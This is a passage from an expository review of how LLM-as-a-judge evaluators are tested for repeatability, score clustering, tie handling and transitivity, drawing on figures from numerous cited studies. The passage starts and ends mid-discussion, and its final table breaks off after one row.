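Still, exact match can badly overrate a constant judge. RewardBench's standard loading program puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picks the first answer would match every label. Kappa would be zero for every judge, however good, because the labels never vary. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions and got kappas from 0.616 to 0.898. They recommend checking that a judge with repeatability above 0.95 also has a position bias below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

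### Repeats at temperature zero

Norman and colleagues ran all their judges at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word. In principle, the same input then always produces the same output, so high repeatability is nearly automatic.

Suppose a model giving a one-word verdict assigns "first" a probability of 51% and "second" 49%. At temperature 1, where the model picks words in proportion to their probabilities, its verdicts will split almost evenly. At temperature zero, it will return "first" every time, just as a model that assigns "first" 99% would.

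Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how fixing the output affects accuracy. Three models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles, in three runs with random sampling and then with sampling switched off. The accuracy figures below are balanced accuracies against human labels.

| Judge | Repeatability with sampling | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
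|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Without sampling, Llama is as repeatable as Qwen but still about 21 points less accurate. Switching off sampling lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points compared with a single sampled run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. The paper's conclusion that it hurts performance holds mainly in comparison with the majority vote, which was 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than the fixed output.

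When sampling was on, the same models' verdicts were even less repeatable on MT-Bench, with alphas of 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563. Qwen, the most consistent of them, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Models that run on a company's servers can change their answers even at temperature zero. In Yagubyan's study, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) lists three likely causes. Rounding errors differ when a server processes requests in batches of different sizes, some models send a request through different parts of the network depending on what else is in the batch, and providers spread requests over different hardware.

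The remaining variation depends on the model and the task. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark a small set of Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature zero. Agreement between runs was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), 89% to 94% of marks on structured physics questions were identical across five runs, but no essay got the same mark every time. The model ranked the essays in a similar order in each run, yet the correlation with the human ranking never exceeded 0.26.

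### What repeats do measure

Repeats measure how much a verdict depends on chance when the question, answers and prompt stay the same. Zhu (2026) calls this "decode-time noise" in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Testing whether the judge is right requires correct labels, and testing whether its verdict depends on the wording of the instructions requires varying that wording.

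Measuring a judge's noise helps in deciding how many times to ask it each question. Yagubyan drew small random samples from the 50 trials on each question and checked how often the majority in the sample matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 trials to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own long-run verdict, which may be wrong, so a judge that always returned "first" would need only one trial.

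A majority vote removes only errors that differ between repeats. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors made by copies of the same judge on LLMBar. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models, so additional votes mostly repeated the first one's mistakes. For MiniMax models it was between 0.66 and 0.71, which leaves more errors that a vote can correct.

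A single average can also hide where the noise is. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five repeats and separate figures for the share of questions on which the verdict ever changed and the average flip rate on those questions. A judge that occasionally changes its verdict on every question can have the same overall flip rate as one that answers at random on a few, but only the second can be fixed by setting aside those few questions or asking them more often.

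Repeats also provide a baseline for other tests. When Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, but some of those changes could be due to chance where the pairs were close. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a judge's agreement across different wordings with its agreement across plain repeats. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with ordered ratings and by at most 0.057 on the others.

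## How middling scores look repeatable

Of the three tests, only the repeat test can reveal a flaw in a pointwise judge, however bad its scores are. A program that gave each answer a fixed random score would pick the same answer in both orders and produce a perfectly consistent ranking. A judge can pass even the repeat test by giving nearly every answer the same score.

Suppose one judge returns a 3 on 90% of its calls, whatever the answer, and splits the other 10% evenly between 2 and 4. Two of its calls on the same answer match 81.5% of the time. A second judge reads the answers and gives the right score 60% of the time, but scores one point too high on 20% of calls and one point too low on another 20%. Two of its calls on the same answer match only 44% of the time. The first judge looks more repeatable, although it scores the tilt answer and the distance answer alike. The same problem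 arises when the favourite score isn't in the middle, as with a judge that gives everything an 8 out of 10.

### Hedging as the best guess

Researchers often grade a judge's scores by squared error, the square of the gap between the judge's score and the correct one. Say the correct scores for the tilt, daylight and distance answers are 5, 3 and 1, and the judge can't tell the three apart. If it gives each of them a 3, its squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, an average of 2.67. If it picks 5, 3 or 1 at random each time, the average is 5.33, twice as much. For a judge that always gives the score *c*,

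*average squared error = variance of the correct scores + (c − average correct score)²*

The second term disappears when *c* is the average, so a judge with no information does best by giving the average every time. With some information, the best score is the expected value given what the judge knows, a rule that *REAL* (2026) discusses as a basis for training judges. The less the judge knows, the closer its best scores lie to the overall average. A narrow spread can therefore be a rational answer to a scoring rule as well as a habit. (Nobody grades an off-the-shelf judge by squared error while it works, so the argument explains its behaviour only if something in its training had a similar effect.)

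*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings by people who had experience in the relevant occupation. These workers rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. The paper included a control that ignored the responses and always returned the average rating from a separate training set, about 6.9. The control's average differed from the workers' average by 0.05 points, less than any real judge's did. But it couldn't rank any pair of responses, and because 6.9 is below 7, it accepted none of them, while the workers accepted 61.1%.

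Lyu and Thompson also rescaled the real judges' scores to predict the workers' ratings. The best rescaled judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in those ratings, and well-calibrated predictions that explain so little must lie close together. The workers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the predictions should have a standard deviation of about 0.57. Such scores match the average rating but miss the extremes. When they applied the cut-off of 7 to the rescaled scores, the share of accepted responses was off by 10.7 percentage points for the median judge.

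### Comparing the spread with the noise

The *intraclass correlation* compares how much scores differ between answers with how much they differ between repeats. *Metric Match* (2026) describes it as the extent to which the total variance comes from differences between groups rather than within them. Here, each group consists of the repeated scores for one answer:

*intraclass correlation = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between repeats)*

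The variance between answers is the variance of their long-run average scores. A value near 1 means that the scores depend almost entirely on which answer the judge sees, and a value near 0 means that they are almost all noise. Here are two invented judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between answers | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Variance between repeats | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.80 | 0.50 |
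| Average difference between two repeats | 0.80 points | 0.16 points |
| Average difference between two answers' long-run scores | 1.60 points | 0.16 points |
| Chance that single scores rank two answers as the long-run scores would | 85% | 75% |

The last three rows assume that both kinds of variation follow a bell curve. Judge B looks five times steadier, but its scores are a weaker guide to which answer it prefers. Rounding to whole numbers makes the contrast starker. If B's scores lie around 3, it returns a 3 about 99% of the time and gives the same score on about 98% of repeats. Judge A gives the same score on about 37% of repeats, if we ignore the limits of the scale.

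Whether B's narrow spread is a problem depends on how it compares with the noise and whether rounding removes it. Narrowness alone isn't a problem, since multiplying all of B's scores by ten would raise both variances to 2.0 and leave the correlation at 0.50.

For the middle-score judge, both variances are zero, so the intraclass correlation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. But if a judge at temperature zero gave 99 answers a 3 and one answer a 4, and repeated those scores exactly, its intraclass correlation would be 1. A judge that scored answers by their length would also get a 1. Any report of the coefficient should therefore include both variances, though neither measures whether the scores are correct.

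Yagubyan collected 50 pointwise scores for each answer, on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, variation between repeated scores of the same answer accounted for about 45% of the variance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so an 8 and a 9 from single calls are weak evidence that two answers differ. The other 55%, which Yagubyan attributes to differences in quality, also includes the effect of anything else the judge responds to in the same way every time, such as length or style.

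### Where real judges' scores cluster

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer. GPT-4 had already preferred one answer in each pair. The scores bunched near the top of the scale, and even many of the rejected answers averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10. The study reports how often the preferred answer scored higher, and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between the two is the tie rate, from which the last column below follows. These are results on the 1–5 scale:

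| Judge | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Preferred answer scored lower | Correct when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 74% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |

When ties counted as correct, InternLM reached 85.9%, not far behind Llama's 92.6%, although its choices were hardly better than a coin toss. A judge that always gave the middle score would reach 100%. Qwen2.5 was one of the two most repeatable judges in the study, yet it tied on more than half the pairs. For a given answer, 70% to 80% of its scores matched its most frequent score. A scale from 1 to 10 halved InternLM's ties, but it was correct on only 52% of the pairs where the two scores differed, so the finer scale mostly replaced ties with guesses.

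Lyu and Thompson found that Llama-3.3-70B was nearly constant as a judge, giving almost every workplace response an 8 and accepting 97.9% of them. It gave different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs that the workers had rated differently. It was right on 63.1% of those, a respectable rate for that study, but its accuracy across all the pairs falls to 50.7% if each tie counts as half right. Llama was among the best judges in Girrbach and colleagues' study, so the clustering of scores evidently depends on the material and the prompt as well as the model.

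Qwen3 and GPT-OSS judges differed in the same way in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which had them score solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The Qwen3 judges put most scores near 10, while the GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. On the workplace responses, GPT-OSS-120B discriminated less, tying on 47% of the pairs when it scored one response at a time.

In studies of peer review, low variance can be mistaken for consistency. In tests of *GUIDE* (2025), a system that advises on research ideas, the variance of the ratings was 1.46 for human reviewers and between 0.10 and 0.26 for language models. The paper concludes that the models "rate more consistently", but this is variance across submissions, and a reviewer who gave every submission a 6 would have none. Some of the human variance is probably disagreement between reviewers, so the models may have missed less of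 the difference in quality between submissions than the gap suggests. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews with the rating from a separate human reviewer. In reviews written entirely by language models, the scores for soundness, presentation and contribution barely rose with that rating.

Changing the prompt can shift the scores a judge clusters around without spreading them out. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a model gave most papers an 8 under ordinary instructions, and gave about 73% of them a 6 when told to be tougher. Another automated reviewer, AgentReview, gave mostly scores between 4 and 6, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests that its instructions discouraged high scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that changing the range of available scores also affects the results, with some of the largest shifts when the range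 is narrow or starts at an unusual number. By contrast, one judge in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) favoured a score of 4, and reordering or relabelling the scores in the instructions mostly left such preferences in place.

Scores can also shrink towards the middle while a common measure of agreement stays high. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score 597 clock drawings, from a screening test for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Each score had about 100 drawings. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, against 91% for the best image model trained for the task. Yet it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans scored 5. A judge that scored every 0 as a 1 and every 5 as a 4, but made no other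 errors, would still come within one point of the human score on every drawing.

Some errors go towards the middle only because a wrong score for a drawing at the end of the scale can't go any other way. But GPT-5 made errors towards the middle more often than the trained model did (34.0% against 25.6%). Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could give extreme scores but avoided them, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. Those figures would fit at least as well if it couldn't tell the two groups apart. Thirty scored examples covering the whole scale raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only from 35% to 41%. The researchers suspect that models pick up a human dislike of extreme ratings when they learn from human preferences, but they didn't test this.

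Clustered scores also lose their value in training methods that compare several attempts at the same problem. If the judge gives every attempt the same score, the score does nothing to rank them, which *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves for one such method.

### Using the average instead of the most likely score

A model that scores an answer assigns a probability to each possible score before it writes one down. Suppose it puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 for the tilt answer, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 for the daylight answer. The most likely score, or *mode*, is 4 both times. The probability-weighted average, or *mean*, is 4.4 for the tilt answer and 3.6 for the daylight answer. Taking the mode therefore produces a tie even though the judge's probabilities favor the tilt answer. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes this more formally as mapping different distributions to the same score.

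This mean still belongs to one answer, so it differs from the hedge of giving every answer the overall average.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on four judges, using pairs from RewardBench and those MT-Bench pairs on which all the human raters agreed. They tested pointwise scoring and two kinds of pairwise judging, with and without a written explanation before the verdict. A tie counted as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These are the RewardBench results for two of the judges when they scored answers separately from 1 to 9, without an explanation:

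| Judge | Accuracy with mode | Accuracy with mean | Ties with mode | Mean's accuracy on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Replacing ties accounts for nearly all of the gain. A tie counts as half right, so replacing ties on 17% of pairs with verdicts that have a 72% chance of being right adds 3.7 points, out of GPT-4o's total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

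A finer scale doesn't break ties as well as taking the mean does. When Wang and colleagues let the judges score from 1 to 99, the mode still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama, while the mean rounded to a whole number tied on only 3% and 7%. The mode probably still tied that often because models tend to reuse a few numbers. On a 101-point scale, GPT-5 used about 20 different scores.

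Asking for an explanation before the score narrowed the distribution of scores, so repeated draws agree more often. On RewardBench, the standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 for GPT-4o on the nine-point scale, and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama. But Llama's accuracy using the mean score also fell, from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's changed by less than a percentage point. The results with explanations use only one per answer, and a judge that wrote a new explanation each time might vary more.

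The four judges are old by now, but later work has found similar results. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores calculated from the whole distribution usually beat single scores. Girrbach and colleagues found that the weighted mean raised average accuracy by up to 5 points, although it failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, which didn't follow the prompt for it. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities. And because the mean almost never produces an exact tie, it will rank two equally good answers on even a tiny difference in probability.

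### When the answers really are alike

A judge can have a low intraclass correlation because the answers it scored were similar in quality. If judge A from the earlier table scored only good answers, the variance between answers might fall from 2.0 to 0.1. With the same noise, its correlation would drop from 0.80 to 0.17. Statisticians call this *restricted range*.

Zhu demonstrates it with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that measures how far the items of a test go together, so that an answer that does well on one item tends to do well on the others. For *K* yes-or-no items it takes a form called KR-20:

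*KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)*

Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each of 210 short science answers against a list of ten claims that the answer might contain. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers for which its output was readable, the judge was wrong on 4.72% of the claims. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so if 0.52 is read as the judge's reliability, a judge that made no errors would appear almost equally reliable.

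The match was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, the coefficient would have been about 0.47, but they clustered within answers and questions, which raised it. The sample is also small, at 13 questions. Simulations give stronger evidence that the coefficient depends on how much the answers vary. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each claim, and 0.68 when that chance varied between 10% and 90% from answer to answer. In another pair of simulations, a judge with 20% errors had a slightly higher KR-20 than one with 10% errors because the answers it graded varied more.

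This undermines fixed pass marks. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) concludes that a model is basically unfit for judging if a related coefficient is below 0.7. Zhu objects that the coefficient depends on how much the scored samples differ. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) make a safer comparison in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, because they calculate alpha for four judges on the same Arena-Hard Auto questions and answers. Even there, a judge whose errors cluster could get a higher alpha than a more accurate one.

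Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the answers with any such coefficient and, where correct verdicts exist, calculating it on those too. Comparing a judge's verdicts with the correct ones also shows which kind of error it tends to make, which the coefficient can't show. Haiku, for example, accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

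Restricted range probably affected Yagubyan's intraclass correlations as well. The study deliberately paired good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so some of the bunching in the scores was correct. With the same amount of noise, answers as varied as judge A's would have given a correlation of about 0.85. In the extreme case, if three chatbots all gave the tilt answer, a judge that scored them 5, 5 and 5 would be correct, but its coefficient would be undefined.

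Llama's near-constant 8s on the workplace responses can't be justified this way. The workers' ratings varied widely. Some of that variation may be personal taste, since each response had only one rating. But the best judge in the study agreed with the workers on 65.8% of pairs, counting ties as half right, so the responses differed in ways that a model could detect.

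## What ties do to tests of transitivity

If every comparison has a winner, a judge can fail the transitivity test on three answers only by forming a cycle. If the prompt allows ties, the judge can also fail in other ways. For example, it might tie the tilt answer with the daylight answer and the daylight answer with the distance answer, but still prefer the tilt answer to the distance answer. This is an *indifference violation*. If a tie means that two answers are equally good, the two ties imply that all three are equally good, which contradicts the judge's preference for the tilt answer.

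A judge that always declares a tie commits neither fault, because its verdicts fit a ranking in which every answer shares first place. Ties cause violations only when the judge also picks winners in other comparisons.

### The ways three verdicts can fail

Three comparisons with three possible verdicts each can come out in 27 ways, and 13 of them fit a ranking:

| Ties among the three verdicts | Possible patterns | Fit a ranking | Don't fit |
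|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two failures without ties are cycles. The six with one tie are broken chains. For example, the tilt answer beats the daylight answer and the daylight answer beats the distance answer, but the tilt and distance answers tie. The six with two ties are indifference violations.

Suppose a judge ignores the answers, declares a tie with probability *t* and otherwise tosses a coin. Then

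*violation rate = (1 − t)³/4 + 3t(1 − t)²/2 + 3t²(1 − t)*

The three terms are the cycles, the broken chains and the indifference violations. The rate is 25% without ties, rises to about 60% when the judge ties on 55% of comparisons, and falls back below 25% only when the judge ties on more than 90%. Ties therefore make this judge look worse until they become very common, much as they do on the swap test.

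A test that counts only cycles uses the first term alone, so every extra tie improves the judge's result. At a tie rate of 50%, only 3% of triples are cyclic.

### Judges that miss small differences

A judge can produce indifference violations without any randomness or bias. Suppose the tilt, daylight and distance answers have qualities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the judge picks the better answer when the gap in quality is above some threshold and declares a tie otherwise.

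| Threshold | Tilt against daylight (gap 0.6) | Daylight against distance (gap 0.6) | Tilt against distance (gap 1.2) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | tilt | daylight | tilt | none |
| 1.0 | tie | tie | tilt | indifference |
| 1.5 | tie | tie | tie | none |

A developer who starts with the judge at 1.0 can reduce the violation rate to zero by making the judge either more or less sensitive to differences. Despite its violation, the judge at 1.0 is more useful than the one at 1.5. The one winner it picks is correct, and counting wins and losses gives the right ranking, since the tilt answer has one win, the daylight answer has no wins or losses, and the distance answer has one loss.

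The same thing happens with more answers. The next table assumes six answers with qualities 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which gives 15 pairs and 20 triples. The last column shows the results when the prompt forbids ties and the judge picks a winner at random for every pair it can't tell apart.

| Smallest gap the judge notices | Pairs it ties | Triples with an indifference violation | Cyclic triples if it must guess |
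|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

If ties are allowed, the judge that is worst at telling answers apart scores as well on transitivity as the best one. Forced choice has the advantage that the violation rate never falls as the judge gets worse, but this depends on the judge guessing at random when it can't separate two answers. A judge that settled close pairs by a fixed habit, such as picking the longer answer, could avoid many of the cycles.

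There is also an old argument that the judge in the middle of the table made no error. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce introduced *semiorders* to describe preferences with limited acuity. In a semiorder, each item has a numerical score, and one item ranks above another only if its score is higher by more than a margin of error. The standard example is a person who can't tell 7 grams of sugar from 8, or 8 from 9, but prefers 9 grams to 7, which we wouldn't call irrational.

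Semiorders still rule out a lot. They allow indifference violations but not cycles or broken chains: if the gap between the first two answers is above the threshold, and so is the gap between the next two, the total gap must be as well. Nor can a fourth answer tie with all three members of a chain in which the first beats the second and the second beats the third, because the ends of the chain are more than two thresholds apart. A test for semiorders would therefore excuse an honest judge with limited acuity and still catch many real contradictions. (It would also pass the always-tie judge, whose threshold is simply larger than any gap.)

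Indifference violations are contradictions if a tie means "equally good", but they can be excused if it means "I can't tell".

### The first-slot judge

The first-slot judge's score depends entirely on the order in which the test shows the answers in each pair. Suppose the test always shows the tilt answer before the daylight answer, and both before the distance answer. The judge then picks tilt over daylight, daylight over distance and tilt over distance, so its verdicts fit a perfect ranking that matches the order of the list. If the order were reversed, the judge would be just as consistent but would rank the distance answer, which is wrong, first.

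If the test instead randomises the order separately for each pair, every verdict amounts to a coin toss, and one triple in four is cyclic on average. Combining the verdicts from both orders turns every pair into a tie, so the violations disappear again.

Gupta and Kumar's prompt accepted only "A" or "B", so no judge could call every pair a tie. But they don't report which summary came first. The 40,320 calls they report are exactly enough for 30 documents, 28 pairs, four judges, four criteria and three repeats, so they can't include a separate pass with the order swapped. If the order was fixed, a judge that always picked the first summary would have produced no cycles.

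When Mistral-Small judged coherence, only 4.1% of its triples were cyclic, far below the 25% expected from coin tosses, so most of its verdicts fitted a ranking. But its ranking of the eight summarisation systems had a correlation of 0.071 with the human ranking, agreeing on 15 of 28 pairs. GPT-4o-mini, with 1.4% of triples cyclic, reached 0.714, or 24 of 28 pairs. Mistral's few cycles and low agreement could be explained by a bias towards one position, if each pair of systems was always shown in the same fixed order, or by a stable preference that the human raters didn't share.

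### When a judge's preferences are nearly even

Cycles matter because some leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline. AlpacaEval, an automatic test with 805 instructions, works this way. Its ranking is trustworthy only if a model that does better against the baseline than another model would also beat that model directly.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption with 20 models. When they used each model in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. They found no cycles among the models' overall win rates but many on individual instructions.

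Their main prompt forced a choice. Instead of recording just the winner, they took the probability that the judge assigned to each answer and averaged it over both orders. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie. They also repeated the analysis without this band, so the same verdicts can be scored with and without near-ties. These are the shares of instructions with a violation, for four groups of three models:

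| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

(Two of the 14 violation patterns that the paper lists do fit a ranking, but these are probably misprints, because the rates without the band are too low to include such ordinary results.)

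For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the band raises the violation rate at least tenfold. This judge favoured one position so strongly that on more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences. Averaging over the two orders left many of its preferences close to one half. The band turns these into ties, which violate transitivity when combined with the remaining strict preferences.

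Without the band, GPT-3.5-Turbo looks excellent, with fewer violations than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four groups. One of these is the group of closely matched models, where GPT-4-Turbo ought to have the advantage. Xu and colleagues suggest that once averaging has removed most of the position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decide the winner. A fixed bias produces a ranking and therefore few cycles. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the numbers. If it is right, GPT-3.5-Turbo's low violation rates are a clear case of degenerate consistency.

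For GPT-4-Turbo, too, most violations came from instructions where the order of the answers changed its preferences. In the closely matched group, there was a violation on only one of the 217 instructions where all three preferences stayed the same when the order was swapped, compared with 67 of the other 588.

The researchers also tried a prompt that let GPT-4-Turbo declare a tie if the answers were equally good *or* if it couldn't decide, which combines the two meanings of a tie. They conclude that allowing ties makes violations more likely. Whether it does depends on the scoring. The table gives the number of instructions with a violation in the closely matched group when the judge explained its reasoning first:

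| Prompt | Violations with band | Violations without band |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 153 | 47 |
| Ties allowed | 144 | 92 |
| Forced choice, with a checklist | 177 | 52 |
| Ties allowed, with a checklist | 193 | 139 |

Without the band, allowing ties at least roughly doubles violations. With the band, the difference is small and changes direction, presumably because the band had already created many ties under the forced-choice prompt.

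Asking for reasoning had a larger effect. With the band, violations rose from 68 under the plain forced-choice prompt to 153, although the judge's preferences became less sensitive to order. Xu and colleagues think reasoning brings out inconsistent criteria. Alternatively, a judge may put nearly all its probability on whichever answer its reasoning favors. If its reasoning then favors the other answer after the swap, the average falls close to one half and counts as a tie.

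### Removing violations by breaking ties

If ties cause most of the violations, breaking them should remove most of the violations. *TrustJudge* breaks ties and defines two kinds of inconsistency to measure the result.

The first measure, *score-comparison inconsistency*, applies to a judge that both scores answers separately and compares them in pairs. A pair is inconsistent if the answer with the higher score does not win the comparison, or if the scores are equal but the comparison has a winner. The second, *pairwise transitivity inconsistency*, is the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation. A violation can be a cycle or a broken chain, both of which the paper calls "circular", or an indifference violation. A judge that gave every answer a 3 and called every pair a tie would score zero, the best possible result, on both measures.

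The baseline in the experiments uses two-order aggregation with a prompt that already allows ties, so it has two sources of ties. The paper attributes most of the transitivity violations to ties. Its main remedy is to add up the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities for the tilt and distance answers:

| | Tilt wins | Distance wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
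| Tilt answer first | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Distance answer first | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Sum | 100% | 85% | 15% |

The most likely verdict favors the tilt answer in one order and the distance answer in the other, so the baseline records a tie. *TrustJudge* adds up each outcome's probability across the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest sum, which here is a win for the tilt answer. It can still return a tie if a tie has the largest sum. An alternative version keeps the verdict from the order in which the text is more predictable to the judging model. This is harder to justify, since predictable text isn't necessarily better.

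The experiments used questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, with answers from a wide range of models. The accuracy measure is exact match, the share of pairs on which the judge names the labelled winner:

| Judge | Sets of four with a violation | Sets of five with a violation | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.42% → 8.07% | 54.69% → 17.76% | 72.06% → 78.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.26% → 3.79% | 37.03% → 8.46% | 75.67% → 81.68% |
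| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.23% → 1.94% | 15.22% → 4.40% | 80.42% → 81.61% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% → 2.83% | 24.33% → 6.01% | 78.67% → 81.51% |

Both measures improve for every judge, but the gain in exact match is weak evidence that the method extracts real information. Exact match counts every tie as wrong, so any way of breaking ties will raise it, even choosing at random, which would pick the labelled winner half the time.

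Breaking the baseline's ties by coin toss could match these gains if ties made up enough of its misses. A coin toss would settle half the ties correctly on average, so it would match Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 6.01 points if the baseline tied on 12.02% of the pairs. The baseline missed 24.33% of the pairs, so ties would have to make up about 49% of the misses. The required share is also 49% for Llama-3.2-3B, but 27% for GPT-4o and 12% for Llama-3.1-70B.

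These shares are plausible. In a separate test by Feng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed 22% of swaps on answers from six different models, and two-order aggregation would have turned all those failures into ties. The questions were different, so the figure is only a rough guide. A baseline that broke its ties at random would settle the matter, but *TrustJudge* doesn't include one.

The fall in violations is a little more informative. Breaking the ties in an indifference violation by coin toss produces a cycle a quarter of the time and a proper ranking otherwise. A broken chain becomes a cycle half the time. Three-way ties, which weren't violations before, become cycles a quarter of the time. So coin tosses would leave at least a quarter as many violations, and probably more. *TrustJudge* left 19% as many for Llama-3.1-8B and between 24% and 27% for the other three judges. At least for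 Llama-3.1-8B, it produced more orderly verdicts than coin tosses would.

More orderly judgments aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Suppose someone broke ties with an arbitrary fixed list of the models that wrote the answers. An indifference violation would then become a cycle under only one of the six possible orders of the three models, and a three-way tie would never become one. On a single triple of either kind, the list would be less likely than a coin to produce a cycle, even though it uses no information about quality.

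The method did less well when three judges assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, leaving 30% to 45% of the violating triples in place. Coin tosses might have done at least as well.

Gupta and Kumar tried a different repair on verdicts without ties. They reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, then compared the resulting coherence rankings with human ones. Relative to counting wins, the repair raised the correlation for Llama-3.1-70B from 0.571 to 0.643, lowered it for GPT-4o-mini from 0.714 to 0.643, and changed nothing for the other two judges.

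### Counting the verdicts that would have to change

Sage, the label-free test that Feng and colleagues published in December 2025, has six answers to each of 650 questions. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so they are much closer in quality.

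Sage has two metrics, and lower is better for both. *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the verdicts from the two orders disagree, which equals one minus swap consistency. *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

These are the results for some of the 13 models in the main test and for a group of graduate students, along with the scores that two trivial judges would get:

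| Judge | Instability, easy | Changes needed, easy | Instability, hard | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 |
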